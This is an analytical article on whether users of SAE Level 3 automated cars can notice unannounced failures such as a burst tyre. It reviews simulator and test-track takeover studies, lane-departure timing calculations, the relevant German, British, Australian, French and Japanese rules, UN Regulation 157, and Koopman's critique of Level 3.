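When a cracked suspension arm breaks, the user has to notice, work out what has happened and steer without an alert. Researchers have studied parts of this task by making a car malfunction without a request to intervene and timing how people respond. In most of these experiments, however, the automation makes a steering error in a mechanically sound car, and the person in the driver's seat is supervising the automation.

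### Silent failures in driving simulators

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, tested 30 drivers in a simulator that moves to reproduce the forces of driving. The automation drove at 70 mph on a motorway. In one drive, people only had to read out words on roadside signs. In the other, they also had to find the upward arrow in a grid of 16 on a touchscreen, which was the non-driving-related task (NDRT). Six times in each 12-minute drive, the automation switched off without a warning and the steering wheel turned by 0.2°, which the researchers chose because it was hard to detect.

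The drivers took over after all 360 failures. On average they needed 1.49 seconds when they only read the signs and 2.18 seconds when they also played the arrow game. (Louw and colleagues print these two figures the wrong way round in one sentence, but the rest of the paper makes clear that the game slowed people down.) Some responses were too late or too clumsy to stop the centre of the car from crossing into the next lane, which happened after about 20 per cent of failures with the game and 8 per cent without it.

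The instructions came close to J3016's idea of receptivity. The drivers did not need to look out for failures, and their main goal was to beat their score in the game. But they knew failures would come, typically every one to three minutes, and they had to keep looking up to read the signs. Even with the game, they directed 34 per cent of their fixations at the road in the ten seconds before a failure. They also got faster with practice, from 2.21 seconds for the first failure of a kind to 1.57 seconds for the third, whereas a Level 3 user may drive for years without any practice.

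The drivers probably saw the straight-road failures more than they felt them. If each degree of steering changes the sideways acceleration by 0.1 m/s², as in the earlier lane-keeping example, a 0.2° turn accelerates the car sideways at only 2 cm/s². That is less than a third of the median threshold Kingma measured for sensing the direction of sideways movement. On bends, the car visibly stopped following the road, and people responded in 1.52 seconds, compared with 2.41 on straight roads.

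In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues varied the urgency of the failure. In a simulator without motion or vehicle sounds, twenty people watched the road with their hands resting on the wheel while the automation steered round a bend at about 18 mph. At some point the car began to turn too much or too little, and the participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. In half the trials they also had to listen for particular letters in a stream of spoken letters.

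Mole and colleagues describe the average result with a simple equation, in seconds:

**Time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available**

The time available runs from the start of the failure until the car would leave the road if nobody acted. The response time is the time available minus the time left at takeover, or 0.64 × time available − 0.33. With 3 seconds available, people took over after about 1.6 seconds and had 1.4 left. With 6 seconds available, they took over after 3.5 seconds and had 2.5 left. People therefore respond more slowly to a mild failure but have more time left when they do. One explanation is that they add up the error they see over time and act when the total is large enough.

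The car left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25 per cent. Listening for letters reduced the time left by only about 0.1 seconds, but when Mole and colleagues used their results to simulate other drivers, it raised the share who would leave the road in a failure with 2 seconds available from 1.3 to 4.4 per cent. They then simulated two examples with a one-second delay added to represent surprise. In these, a car goes straight on at a bend on a rural road or a motorway, and more than 75 per cent of failures ended outside the lane.

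Responses also varied more between trials by the same person than between people, so selecting quick people as users would remove only part of the risk.

### Test tracks and real roads

In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, BMW researchers Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested silent failures near Phoenix, Arizona. Twenty people supervised a car on the highway with their hands off the wheel. A safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift towards the hard shoulder twice, once with an urgent warning and once without. In the 18 cases with usable video, people reacted within 0.4 to 1.4 seconds and brought the car back, although in several cases one wheel had already crossed the line.

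Drivers reacted more slowly without the warning, even though the unannounced drift was always their second. All the drivers were attentive, because the researchers did not allow distraction and triggered a drift only when the driver was watching the road. Eighteen successes out of 18 are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Distracted people did much worse on a test track. DEKRA, a German vehicle-testing company, and Dresden University of Technology put 36 people in a car that drove itself around the Lausitzring at up to 50 km/h. DEKRA's *Automated driving* (2022) describes three failures that came without an alert. The car drove over the line at a stop sign, drifted slowly into the oncoming lane, or swerved around an obstacle that wasn't there. According to TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), a takeover counted as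 successful if the person did the right thing before the point of a potential collision.

Between 24 and 61 per cent of people who were only watching the drive failed to take over successfully, depending on the type of system failure, compared with 58 to 89 per cent of those doing a visual task on a tablet. In the watching group, more than 60 per cent failed at the stop line and more than 30 per cent in the slow drift, so the 24 per cent must be for the sudden swerve. This fits the expectation that an abrupt movement is easier to notice.

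TU Dresden reports that the tablet roughly halved the share of successes, which fits the figures better than DEKRA's report that it roughly doubled the number of failures in every scenario. Failures could not have doubled at the stop line, where 61 per cent already failed without the tablet.

The experiment closest to J3016's case took place on the same track. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes 49 people who believed they were in a Level 3 car, but a safety driver behind a partition was controlling it with a joystick. The participants did whatever they liked during the 40-minute drive, such as answering emails or reading. After several laps, the car signaled them to take over, either because of a stated sensor malfunction or for no apparent reason. A few minutes later, it drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning.

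Nobody took over in time. Six people took over slightly late, when the car was already partly in the oncoming lane, and 40 took over too late or did not react at all. These figures leave three of the 49 people unaccounted for. A result of zero in a group this size suggests that fewer than about 6 per cent of similar people would respond in time under the same conditions.

After the earlier request, these people spent about 44 per cent of their time looking up from their books at the traffic or at the parts of the car relevant to driving. Louw and colleagues' drivers looked at the road no more than that while playing the arrow game, yet they always took over eventually. The two studies measured looking differently, and DEKRA does not separate the people who took over too late from those who never reacted. Still, the contrast suggests that whether people expect a failure matters a great deal,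 as well as how often they look up.

A recent study on public roads came closer to real Level 3 driving but did not test unannounced faults. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, November 2024), eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road while a hidden driver imitated a Level 3 system in Dutch traffic jams. The assessors took over 43 times without a request, for instance because the car had left a large gap in front. They generally stayed attentive, but the researchers had asked them to monitor the system, so the result provides little evidence about users who stop watching the road, as Level 3 allows.

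The table compares the main experiments.

| Study | People and setting | Unannounced failure | Other task | Outcome | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louw and colleagues | 30, moving simulator | Automation switches off | Reading signs | All took over, about 8% left the lane | 1.49 s |
| Louw and colleagues | The same 30 | Automation switches off | Reading signs and arrow game | All took over, about 20% left the lane | 2.18 s |
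| Mole and colleagues | 20, fixed simulator | Steering error on a bend | None, or listening for letters | 0.25% of trials left the road | Longer for milder failures |
| Witt and colleagues | 18, US highway | Drift to the shoulder | None | All regained control | 0.4 to 1.4 s, with or without warning |
| DEKRA, 2022 | 36, test track | Missed stop, drift or swerve | None, or tablet task | 24–61% failed, or 58–89% with the tablet | Not reported |
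| DEKRA, 2024 | 49, test track | Slow drift | Own choice | None took over in time | Not reported |

### Takeovers with and without an alert

An alert helped people on the test track. All 36 participants in the 2022 experiment took over successfully after a false alarm, although there was no danger. In the 2024 experiment, people who received a request took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel.

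Takeovers with and without an alert are best compared within one experiment, and Witt and colleagues found that the same drivers reacted faster with a warning. Across simulator studies, however, alerted takeovers often take longer than unannounced ones. Louw and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which alerted takeovers took 3.12 seconds on average when people were doing a task that occupied their eyes and hands, and 2.54 seconds when they were not. The drivers in Louw and colleagues' own experiment were faster with no request, but they expected a failure every few minutes and kept glancing at the road, whereas a request usually interrupts someone who has stopped paying attention to it.

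People who get a request also know they have some time. TRL's *Other activities during conditional automation* (2021), a review by a British transport research company, reports that drivers tend to use all the time available before taking full control, sometimes to finish what they were doing. A user who feels a violent lurch instead of getting a request might well drop the tablet sooner.

Researchers have not agreed on how much time a user needs to take over, even with an alert. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, report earlier findings that about 7 seconds may allow a safe takeover, but they expect people to need longer in complex traffic or after an absorbing task. All such figures are measured from an alert that the user can hardly miss. An average response time for silent failures is less informative because it leaves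 out everyone who never responded.

### Noticing, understanding and controlling

People may not notice that anything has changed, may notice but not realise they need to act, or may act but fail to control the car.

Most of DEKRA's participants in 2024 did not get past the first two. The drift barely affected their heart rate variability, and DEKRA concludes that most of them did not recognise it as dangerous. It is unclear how many never noticed the drift and how many noticed it but assumed that the car was driving correctly.

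People can see a problem and still not act. Louw and colleagues describe a test-track study by Victor and colleagues in which more than a quarter of drivers hit a stationary obstacle even though they were looking at it. They may have been waiting for the automation to avoid it. But people can also react to an obvious drift without understanding their role. Some of Witt and colleagues' drivers wrongly believed that the system was responsible for the driving, yet they still grabbed the wheel when the car left its lane.

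The drivers in Louw and colleagues' study seem to have checked the dashboard to find out what had happened. In the two seconds after a failure, the share of fixations on the dashboard display and steering wheel rose from 19 to 33 per cent without the game and from 9 to 25 per cent with it. The display correctly showed that the automation was off. After a tyre burst, an ADS that had not detected the fault would still be on, so the same check would wrongly reassure the user.

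Users take longer to understand the traffic than to take hold of the wheel. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* distinguishes perceiving the surroundings, comprehending them and predicting what will happen next. It cites studies in which people needed between 3 and 20 seconds to regain situational awareness after a request to take over. A user who steers away from a lane line may therefore not yet know whether there is a lorry in the next lane.

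Drivers who respond promptly may still not control the car well. In Louw and colleagues' experiment, drivers took over sooner on bends than on straight roads, but 32 of the 50 lane departures happened on bends, where the car needed more correction. Mole and colleagues found that people who were also listening for letters steered about 12 per cent less at first than others who took over with the same time left. Some of the BMW drivers instead steered so strongly that the safety driver had to help steady the car. TRL reports that drivers may drift across lane lines in the first few seconds after any takeover, as they get used to steering again.

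All the participants took over a mechanically sound car. The steering error ended when the automation did, so they only had to correct its effects. A burst tyre keeps pulling the car to one side after the driver takes over, and the car may also brake and corner poorly. The success rates in these experiments therefore probably overstate how well drivers would control a car after a mechanical failure.

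### Mechanical faults and absorbed users

None of these experiments tests J3016's case, in which a mechanical fault occurs without an alert while the user may be absorbed in something else. DEKRA's 2024 experiment came closest because participants chose their own activity and did not know that a silent failure was coming. But their car drifted slowly, without the bang, rumble or sudden tug of a burst tyre, and a request a few minutes earlier had made them more watchful.

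Blow-out experiments have the opposite gap. Aki, Iume and colleagues (2024), in *Study on Driver's Driving Behavior Depending on the Occurrence Location*, used a simulator with a small motion platform to measure how drivers behave when a tyre bursts and to test whether information given by sound after the burst helps. The participants were already driving, with both hands in position to feel the pull and correct it. This helps to show how hard the car is to control, but not whether someone watching a film would look up.

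Mole and colleagues cite an earlier simulator experiment in which people watching film clips responded more slowly to an unannounced steering drift than people who were driving themselves. This supports the concern about distraction, but the fault was again a drift, not a broken part.

Real failures differ from the experiments in ways that could make people either more or less likely to respond. A burst tyre produces a stronger cue than a drift, so more people should notice it. But a person who has had no failures for years is less prepared than a volunteer who has just had six in a row. We therefore cannot conclude from DEKRA that almost everyone would miss a burst tyre, or from Louw and colleagues that everyone would respond.

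A test of J3016's expectation would need a Level 3 car or a convincing imitation, people occupied with something they had chosen, and a fault they can physically feel, such as a brake that suddenly drags on one wheel. Each person should experience the fault only once, without being told about it beforehand. The test would also need harmless jolts, to measure how often people take over needlessly. Spiessl developed a simulator test of how well people recognise automation errors, which records false interventions as well as missed errors and response times. Tasks that required active engagement impaired recognition the most, which suggests that the proposed test should include games as well as films.

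### How much time a failure leaves

Simple mechanics can show whether the measured response times would be fast enough. A car with a constant sideways acceleration *a* moves ½*at*² in *t* seconds. If the distance from the side of the car to the lane line is *d*, then:

**Time available = √(2d / a)**

Suppose the line is 0.8 m away, the fault accelerates the car sideways at 0.5 m/s², and the ADS does not correct it. The user has √(1.6 / 0.5), or about 1.8 seconds, before the car reaches the line. The next table shows how far this car would have moved by the time people in the experiments responded.

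| Response | Response time | Sideways movement by then |
|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead, hands on the wheel (Mole and colleagues' equation) | 0.8 s | 17 cm |
| Slowest attentive BMW driver (Witt and colleagues) | 1.4 s | 51 cm |
| Reading signs (Louw and colleagues) | 1.5 s | 56 cm |
| Reading signs and playing the arrow game (Louw and colleagues) | 2.2 s | 119 cm |
| Own activity, hands on the wheel after a request (DEKRA, 2024) | 5.1 s | 6.5 m |

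The 0.8 seconds is an extrapolation, because the most urgent failure Mole and colleagues tested left 2.2 seconds. The last distance is nearly two lane widths, so the car would probably have hit something before moving that far.

The user also has to start steering before the car reaches the line, because it will keep moving sideways until the correction stops it. If the user's steering accelerates the car back towards the lane centre at *b*, the latest moment to respond is:

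**Latest response = √(2d / (a(1 + a/b)))**

With firm steering (*b* = 2 m/s²), the limit is 1.6 seconds. Real steering takes a moment to build up, so the true limit is somewhat earlier. The average sign reader would barely keep the car in its lane, and the average arrow player would let it leave the lane.

A weaker pull leaves more time but is harder to feel. To leave 5.1 seconds, the average for people who received a request, the pull could be no stronger than about 6.2 cm/s², which is close to Kingma's median threshold. So if the ADS does nothing, almost any pull that an absorbed user could feel would take the car over the line in less time than the average user needed after a request. A bang or a hard tug might make users respond faster, but they would have to respond several times faster to deal with a strong pull on a motorway.

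The film-watcher with the burst tyre therefore depends on the ADS to keep steering for a few seconds, even though J3016 does not guarantee that it can. Slow traffic also gives the user more time. If the fault makes the car follow the same curve at any speed, a car at 18 km/h takes six times as long to reach the line as one at 108 km/h, so the 1.8 seconds becomes about 11. But the sideways acceleration is 36 times smaller, or 1.4 cm/s², so the user would have to notice the bang or the tilt of the car instead. J3016 sets its tyre example in stop-and-go traffic, where the user has the best chance of reaching the shoulder.

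A slow leak gives the user plenty of time to take over. Suppose the leak adds 1 cm/s² of sideways pull every minute, and the ADS can correct up to 1 m/s², as in the earlier lane-keeping example. The ADS would hold the car in its lane for 100 minutes, and during that time the user would have no sideways movement to notice.

After that, the uncorrected part of the pull grows from zero at a rate *j*, and the time to the lane line is:

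**Time available = ∛(6d / j)**

Here *j* is 0.01 m/s² per 60 seconds, so the car reaches the line after about 31 seconds, six times as long as people needed after a request in DEKRA's experiment. But the uncorrected pull at that point is only 0.5 cm/s², less than a tenth of Kingma's median. A person looking at the road would see the drift and could easily correct it, but a person watching a film would be in much the same position as DEKRA's participants during the slow drift. A real tyre would probably start to rumble, or fail, well before the 100 minutes were up, and the user would have a better chance of noticing the rumble than the drift. None of these experiments measured how many people would notice a rumble.

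## Who must notice under laws, vehicle rules and owner's manuals

The experiments do not show how many users absorbed in another activity would notice a burst tyre, but lawmakers still have to decide who is responsible when a user does not. In Germany, the driver of a Level 3 car must respond to "obvious circumstances" even if the car gives no warning. Britain's law reform bodies rejected any such duty in 2022. They wanted the car to either handle the failure itself or alert the user.

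### Germany's "obvious circumstances"

Until 2017 it was doubtful whether drivers in Germany could lawfully do something else while a Level 3 system drove, according to the research service of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. Since 21 June 2017, sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act have allowed drivers to turn away from the traffic and the controls, but they must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. They must take over without delay when the system prompts them. They must also take over when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold.

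Being ready to perceive resembles being receptive in J3016's sense, but it has legal consequences. A driver who noticed nothing may still be negligent if the circumstances were obvious. According to the German federal government's evaluation of these rules, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), whether a driver has complied depends on the individual case. "Without delay" means without culpable hesitation, so there is no fixed number of seconds.

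While parliament was considering the bill, the Bundesrat, its upper house, asked for examples of obvious circumstances in the text of the law. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017) contains the request and the government's reply. The Bundesrat argued that nobody could tell what was obvious until the law settled how attentive the driver had to be:

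- If drivers must watch the road and the car the whole time, even a missed road sign and the speeding that results are obvious.
- If they must watch only some of the time, it takes something like sudden snowfall.
- If they may turn away completely, it takes something like every warning light in the car flashing.

Airline engineers reason in the same way when they ask what a crew would notice during its normal duties. Flashing warning lights are an alert, so the Bundesrat gave no example of an unannounced event that would be obvious to a driver who had turned away completely. It also gave no example of a mechanical fault that the driver could feel, such as a tyre that pulls the car sharply to one side.

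The government agreed in part and said it would consider defining drivers' duties more precisely. The law now lets drivers turn away but requires them to stay ready to perceive, which places them somewhere between the Bundesrat's last two cases. It still gives no examples, so a court would have to decide whether a moderate pull to the left was obvious to someone watching a film.

A court might lack the evidence to decide whether a driver could have recognised a defect. The Bundesrat expected some drivers accused of an offence to claim that the automation was defective and that they could not have recognised the defect. The law provides for a recorder that stores whether the person or the system was driving, whether the system asked the driver to take over, and whether a technical fault occurred. The Bundesrat also wanted it to store the reason for each request and the car's location, among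 other data, but the government refused in order to limit data collection. After an unannounced tyre burst, this recorder would show that there had been no request, but not how hard the car had pulled. Investigators would have to get that from other data in the car, if there were any.

### What the owner's manual can change

The duty to respond to obvious circumstances depends on the conditions for intended use, which the manufacturer largely sets in the owner's manual. The Bundesrat objected that manufacturers could in effect help define their own liability. It also asked which of the manufacturers' statements a driver without technical training could rely on. The Bundesregierung replied that systems differ, so the manufacturer's description has to matter, but that the manual must respect the rules in sections 1a and 1b. It did not expect manufacturers to describe their systems more restrictively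 than the law required, because they would lose sales.

That reply covers only one of a manufacturer's incentives. A company that wants to sell cars has reason to allow their use on many roads and in most weather. But it also has reason to make the list of faults the driver must notice as long as possible, since each fault listed may shift some blame to the driver after a crash.

Whether the driver must take over after a tyre bursts could depend on the manual. If it limits use of the system to cars with sound tyres, a burst tyre clearly ends the intended use, and a driver who should have felt it must take over. If it mentions only roads, speeds and weather, the duty is less certain. The Bundesrat noticed this gap, pointing out that a danger can arise during intended use that the system cannot avert without the driver. It asked the government to consider a duty to take over in any immediate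 danger. The 2021 evaluation lists only the original two duties. Even if the manual doesn't mention tyres, a court could still decide that self-driving on a burst tyre is not an intended use.

*Vollautomatisiert unterwegs* (Kunz, 2018), a German law exam with a model answer, describes an invented case in which the manufacturer of an automated lorry uses a display message to instruct the driver before every trip. He must monitor the vehicle throughout, and take over immediately if a tone sounds or a red light flashes. While he is asleep on one trip, the brakes fail in a way that he could not have noticed even if awake. The automation detects the failure and sounds an alarm, but he sleeps on and the lorry hits a stationary car.

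Kunz finds the driver negligent because operating a dangerous machine creates a duty of its own. The message creates no duty to the injured person, since it is part of the contract between the driver and the manufacturer. Kunz accepts that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is only a passenger, but thinks that anyone using new technology of this kind should be especially careful. His analysis applies the law as it stood before section 1b. Since then, a manufacturer could hardly give such an instruction for a Level 3 system, because the law defines these systems as ones that the driver need not monitor.

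In a footnote, Kunz summarises section 1b as requiring drivers to take over when their intervention becomes obviously necessary. This summary is broader than the law's wording and closer to what the Bundesrat wanted. The difference would matter if a driver's tyre burst and the manual did not mention tyres.

Few drivers have had the chance to use a system covered by these rules. In April 2021, the German government knew of no application to approve a Level 3 car in Germany. Japan had approved a Honda traffic-jam system that was due to go on sale that March. Mercedes-Benz and BMW later won approval but have since paused development.

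### Why the British reviewers rejected the tyre example

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent more than three years reviewing the rules for automated vehicles at the UK government's request. Their main proposal was that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe enough even when the person in the driver's seat responds only to a clear and timely transition demand.

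In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered SAE International's example of a burst tyre and concluded that it expected too much of the user. Even attentive drivers often handle a blow-out badly, and 612 people died in crashes involving blow-outs in the United States in 2019. Drivers tend to panic and brake hard, which makes things worse. The Commissions feared that someone interrupted in another activity would be even more likely to react this way, and thought the ADS was better placed to respond.

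The 612 deaths suggest that blow-outs are too common for a regulator to ignore, but they don't show how often drivers fail, because there is no figure for the blow-outs that drivers handled safely. The Commissions would excuse an ADS from coping with a meteor strike or a plane landing on the motorway, but a burst tyre is clearly not that kind of event. The claim that the ADS is better placed also depends on whether it can detect the burst, not just steer against the pull.

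The Commissions also argued more generally that a list of events users must notice may reflect what the ADS cannot do rather than what an inattentive person can do. Manufacturers could then use the list to blame users for the system's limits. J3016 is open to this criticism because it expects the user to notice faults that a Level 3 ADS need not monitor.

The great majority of respondents to the consultation agreed that users should only have to react to a transition demand. Some said that people could not notice a minor collision or an emergency vehicle while doing other things. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders agreed in principle but warned against "stretching expectations to unrealistic levels". Its example was a small fire inside the car, which the user should obviously deal with even if it did not affect the ADS at first.

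The Law Commissions accepted the example but said it didn't contradict their principle, because responding to a fire in the car is not part of the dynamic driving task. That answer is incomplete, because someone who smells smoke needs the car to stop, and stopping is part of the driving task. A car that met the Commissions' test would still need to give its occupants a simple way to stop it.

There was more disagreement about what should happen if the user ignored a transition demand. A substantial minority wanted the car to be able to reach a safe place out of traffic. The Commissions thought this too strict, because some British motorways have no hard shoulder and human drivers cannot always leave the road either. They settled for requiring at least a controlled stop in the lane with the hazard lights flashing.

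They also wanted every transition demand to include a signal people can feel, such as a vibration, because one person in six has a hearing impairment. An unannounced failure cannot include such a signal. A deaf user might feel a burst tyre but would miss the grinding of a worn part or an ambulance siren.

In a short overview, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission called it "unrealistic" to expect someone who is not watching the road to deal with a tyre blow-out. Their test requires more of the car than SAE Level 3 but, unlike Level 4, lets a manufacturer rely on the user to answer a transition demand, so it does not match any SAE level.

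The Commissions were less fair to the German rule. They mentioned road signs and bad weather as possible obvious circumstances, then objected that a user who was not concentrating would probably miss a road sign. But the Bundesrat had used the road sign only as an example for drivers who must watch the whole time. The Commissions also made the same broader complaint as the Bundesrat, that nobody can tell what counts as obvious.

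### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK Parliament followed much of this advice in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. To be authorised as self-driving, a car must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving.

This definition excludes a system that needs someone to watch for faults in the car. But it refers to monitoring, not receptivity, so a manufacturer might argue that a car still travels autonomously if it relies on its user to feel a blow-out. The authorities would then have to decide whether such a car was safe enough. The Commissions gave a clear answer, but this definition does not include it.

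The Act leaves much of the detail to later rules. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

The Act also gives the user-in-charge, the British legal term for the person in the driver's seat, immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The Law Commissions had recommended that the immunity cover offences from speeding to dangerous driving, but that the person keep other duties, such as insuring the car. In their scheme, the immunity ends when the person takes control or when the time allowed by a transition demand runs out. A person watching a film who failed to react to a burst tyre, with no alert from the car, would therefore be protected in Britain but might be negligent in Germany.

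### Australia, France and Japan

Australia's National Transport Commission recommended in 2021 that a fallback-ready user "remain vigilant" for requests from the ADS, mechanical failures and emergency vehicles, and regain control without undue delay. This goes further than J3016 because it does not limit the mechanical failures to evident ones, and because "vigilant" seems to mean looking out for trouble. The Law Commissions pointed out that it may be hard to say what delay is "undue", which is a problem if the user could be criminally liable for it.

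In France, the user of a Level 3 car must be ready to take over immediately to obey a traffic officer or make way for an emergency vehicle. The provision the Commissions quote does not mention mechanical faults. It assumes users will hear a siren even when they are not looking at the road.

Japan has allowed Level 3 cars on public roads since April 2020, with technical requirements that largely match the UN's, according to the German government. Under Japan's Road Traffic Act, drivers of these cars may use a phone or watch a screen only if the car is free of defects that make it unfit to drive, the system's operating conditions are met, and they could immediately recognise a change in either and take over. Unlike the German rule, the Act does not require the change to be obvious. Read strictly, it would not allow a driver to watch a film that would distract them from noticing a brake fault.

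The table compares how these rules treat a tyre that bursts without an alert.

| Rule or proposal | What it expects of the user |
|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Take over if the failure is evident (a role, not a legal duty) |
| Germany, Road Traffic Act | Take over if it is obvious that the conditions for intended use no longer hold |
| Law Commissions, 2022 | Nothing until a transition demand |
| Australia, 2021 proposal | Remain vigilant for mechanical failures and take over without undue delay |
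| France | No mention of tyres in the quoted provision |
| Japan, Road Traffic Act | Be able to recognise immediately that the car has become unfit to drive |

### What UN rules require of the car

Traffic laws govern what people do, while United Nations regulations set technical requirements that a car must meet before participating countries approve it. Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, the kind of Level 3 system that drives on motorways. According to the United Nations, it came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. It initially allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) describes amendments that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules on changing lanes and responding to emergency vehicles. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* gives 4 January 2023 as the date they took effect.

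The regulation classes faults like the burst tyre as severe vehicle failures, which are electrical or mechanical faults that affect the system's ability to drive and would also affect a human driver. It lists a sudden loss of tyre pressure as an example. The drafters evidently found the term hard to define, since the Netherlands proposed a clearer definition of "severe failure" in January 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*.

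Normally the system issues a transition demand and keeps driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. After a severe vehicle failure, it may begin stopping immediately. The failure may leave it unable to meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still aim to let the driver take over safely.

This gives the car a role that J3016 leaves to the user, but it does not guarantee a safe handover. The system can only respond to a failure it has detected, and its duty is only to "aim" at one. The higher speed limit also makes the problem harder. In ten seconds, a car travels about 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. To give the user the normal time to take over, the ADS would have to control a car with a burst tyre over that distance.

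### Checking that the user is available

Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The system must detect at least two separate signs of this within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head or body movement, or use of the car's controls. Otherwise, it gives a warning, and if the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

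A user watching a film blinks and moves, so they would pass this check even if they would not notice a mechanical fault. Most participants in DEKRA's 2024 track experiment would presumably have passed too, although no participant responded to a silent drift in time.

Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off its own entertainment screens as soon as it issues a transition demand. The Law Commissions recommended that Britain at first allow only screens that do this, which would exclude handheld phones. They also wanted to make it an offence for a user-in-charge to sleep.

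This safeguard does not help after an unannounced failure, because the film keeps playing if there is no transition demand. A user who glances up at a jolt may soon be watching it again. A manufacturer could pause the film after any unusually hard jolt, even if the ADS had found nothing wrong. Potholes would sometimes interrupt the film for a few seconds, but the user would be more likely to look up and notice if the car was still pulling to one side. Strictly speaking, the pause would be an alert, but the ADS would not need to diagnose a failure to give it.

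### Koopman's objection to Level 3

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised J3016's expectation soon after the 2021 edition appeared. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), he argued that telling people both that the car drives itself and that they must react instantly to some failures is a recipe for fatal crashes.

Koopman gave two main reasons. First, what is evident to a car engineer may mean nothing to an ordinary driver. He had seen people driving with smoke pouring out of the back of the car, or on a completely flat tyre, apparently unaware of it. Someone absorbed in a video game would be even less likely to notice than those drivers. Second, a user who did notice might have no time to act. If a wheel came off in fast rush-hour traffic, the car would probably hit another vehicle before the user had taken hold of the steering wheel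 and worked out what was around them.

The smoking cars are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because drivers who notice smoke pull over, and other people on the road mostly see those who have not noticed. But the cars do show that a driver can miss a fault that is obvious from outside.

Koopman's argument about time is stronger, but it depends on speed. His example is set in fast traffic, while the tyre in J3016's example bursts in stop-and-go traffic, where the user has far longer to respond. His objection is therefore much stronger for a system approved for 130 km/h than for one that works only in traffic jams.

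### The reply that J3016 only defines terms

A defender could reply that J3016 is a taxonomy of minimum capabilities and leaves manufacturers free to do more, so it shouldn't be blamed for unsafe cars.

Koopman accepts most of this. He states at the outset that J3016 is not a safety standard and isn't presented as one, and that a Level 3 car might be safe. But he argues that a car that meets only J3016's minimum requirements is unlikely to be safe. The reply defends SAE International against the charge that it should have required more, but doesn't show that such a car would be safe.

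The reply is also weaker when others use the definitions for other purposes. The Australian proposal attached a duty to the term "fallback-ready user" that covers mechanical failures. That turned a description of what some designs assume into an instruction that people may be unable to follow. SAE International cannot prevent this, but lawmakers can, by first asking whether people can do what the description assumes.

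### Testing the alternatives

Koopman suggests several ways to make a Level 3 car safe, or to avoid the need for one. They differ in how much they rely on the car and how much on the user, which a simple formula can show. Let D be the share of dangerous vehicle failures that the car detects and brings safely under control. Let H be the share of the remaining failures that the user handles. Then:

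**Share of failures that nobody handles = (1 − D) × (1 − H)**

J3016 allows a manufacturer to build a Level 3 car that gives no alert for faults outside the automated driving system (ADS). The Law Commissions wanted regulators to assume that no user will notice a fault until the car issues a transition demand. Under German law, a judge decides after a crash whether a particular driver should have noticed the fault. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

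| Design | D | H | Unhandled, per 1,000 dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Level 3, absorbed user | 0 | 0.3 | 700 |
| Minimal Level 3, closely monitored user | 0 | 0.7 | 300 |
| Automatic detection and stopping, no help from the user | 0.95 | 0 | 50 |
| The same, with some help from an absorbed user | 0.95 | 0.1 | 45 |

The user handles a smaller share in the last row than in the first because the failures the car misses are likely to be subtle, and people miss those too. The user's help adds little, but it is still worth having.

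One of Koopman's alternatives is to monitor users well enough that they can be relied on to respond to failures, even though they are not driving. The aim is to raise H. He admits that this is harder than at Level 2, where people already supervise automation poorly, because at Level 3 they have even less to do. The checks in Regulation 157 would not be enough, since they establish only that the user is awake and present. A stricter system could make the user look at the road every few seconds, but then the user could no longer watch a film, and the car would lose most of its advantage over Level 2.

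He notes that this would be easier if the ADS warned the user of every possible failure. No one would then have to decide which failures are evident. But a warning alone would not give the user more time, so the ADS would also have to keep steering.

Another option is to raise D by letting the system operate only where stopping in the lane is acceptably safe, and requiring it to detect every relevant vehicle failure and at least stop the car. In the table, this is better than monitoring the user whenever the car can handle a larger share of failures than a closely monitored person could. The car would also stop whatever the user was doing, even if they were asleep.

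Both conditions are hard to meet. No test can show that a car detects every relevant failure, and stopping in the lane is much riskier in fast traffic than in a jam. In 2021 Koopman thought that Regulation 157 was moving towards this solution because the traffic around a stopped car would be slow. That assumption no longer holds after the increase to 130 km/h. Manufacturers can reduce the risk by limiting their systems to traffic jams, or by building systems that can reach the hard shoulder.

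Koopman's last alternative is to build a Level 4 system, which must reach a minimal risk condition without help. The user would then have no part in the fallback, so nobody would need to define an evident failure for the user, but the car would still need to detect the failure. Koopman also points out that a Level 4 car could comply by pulling over every kilometre and waiting for a driver, possibly in a breakdown lane that is not very safe.

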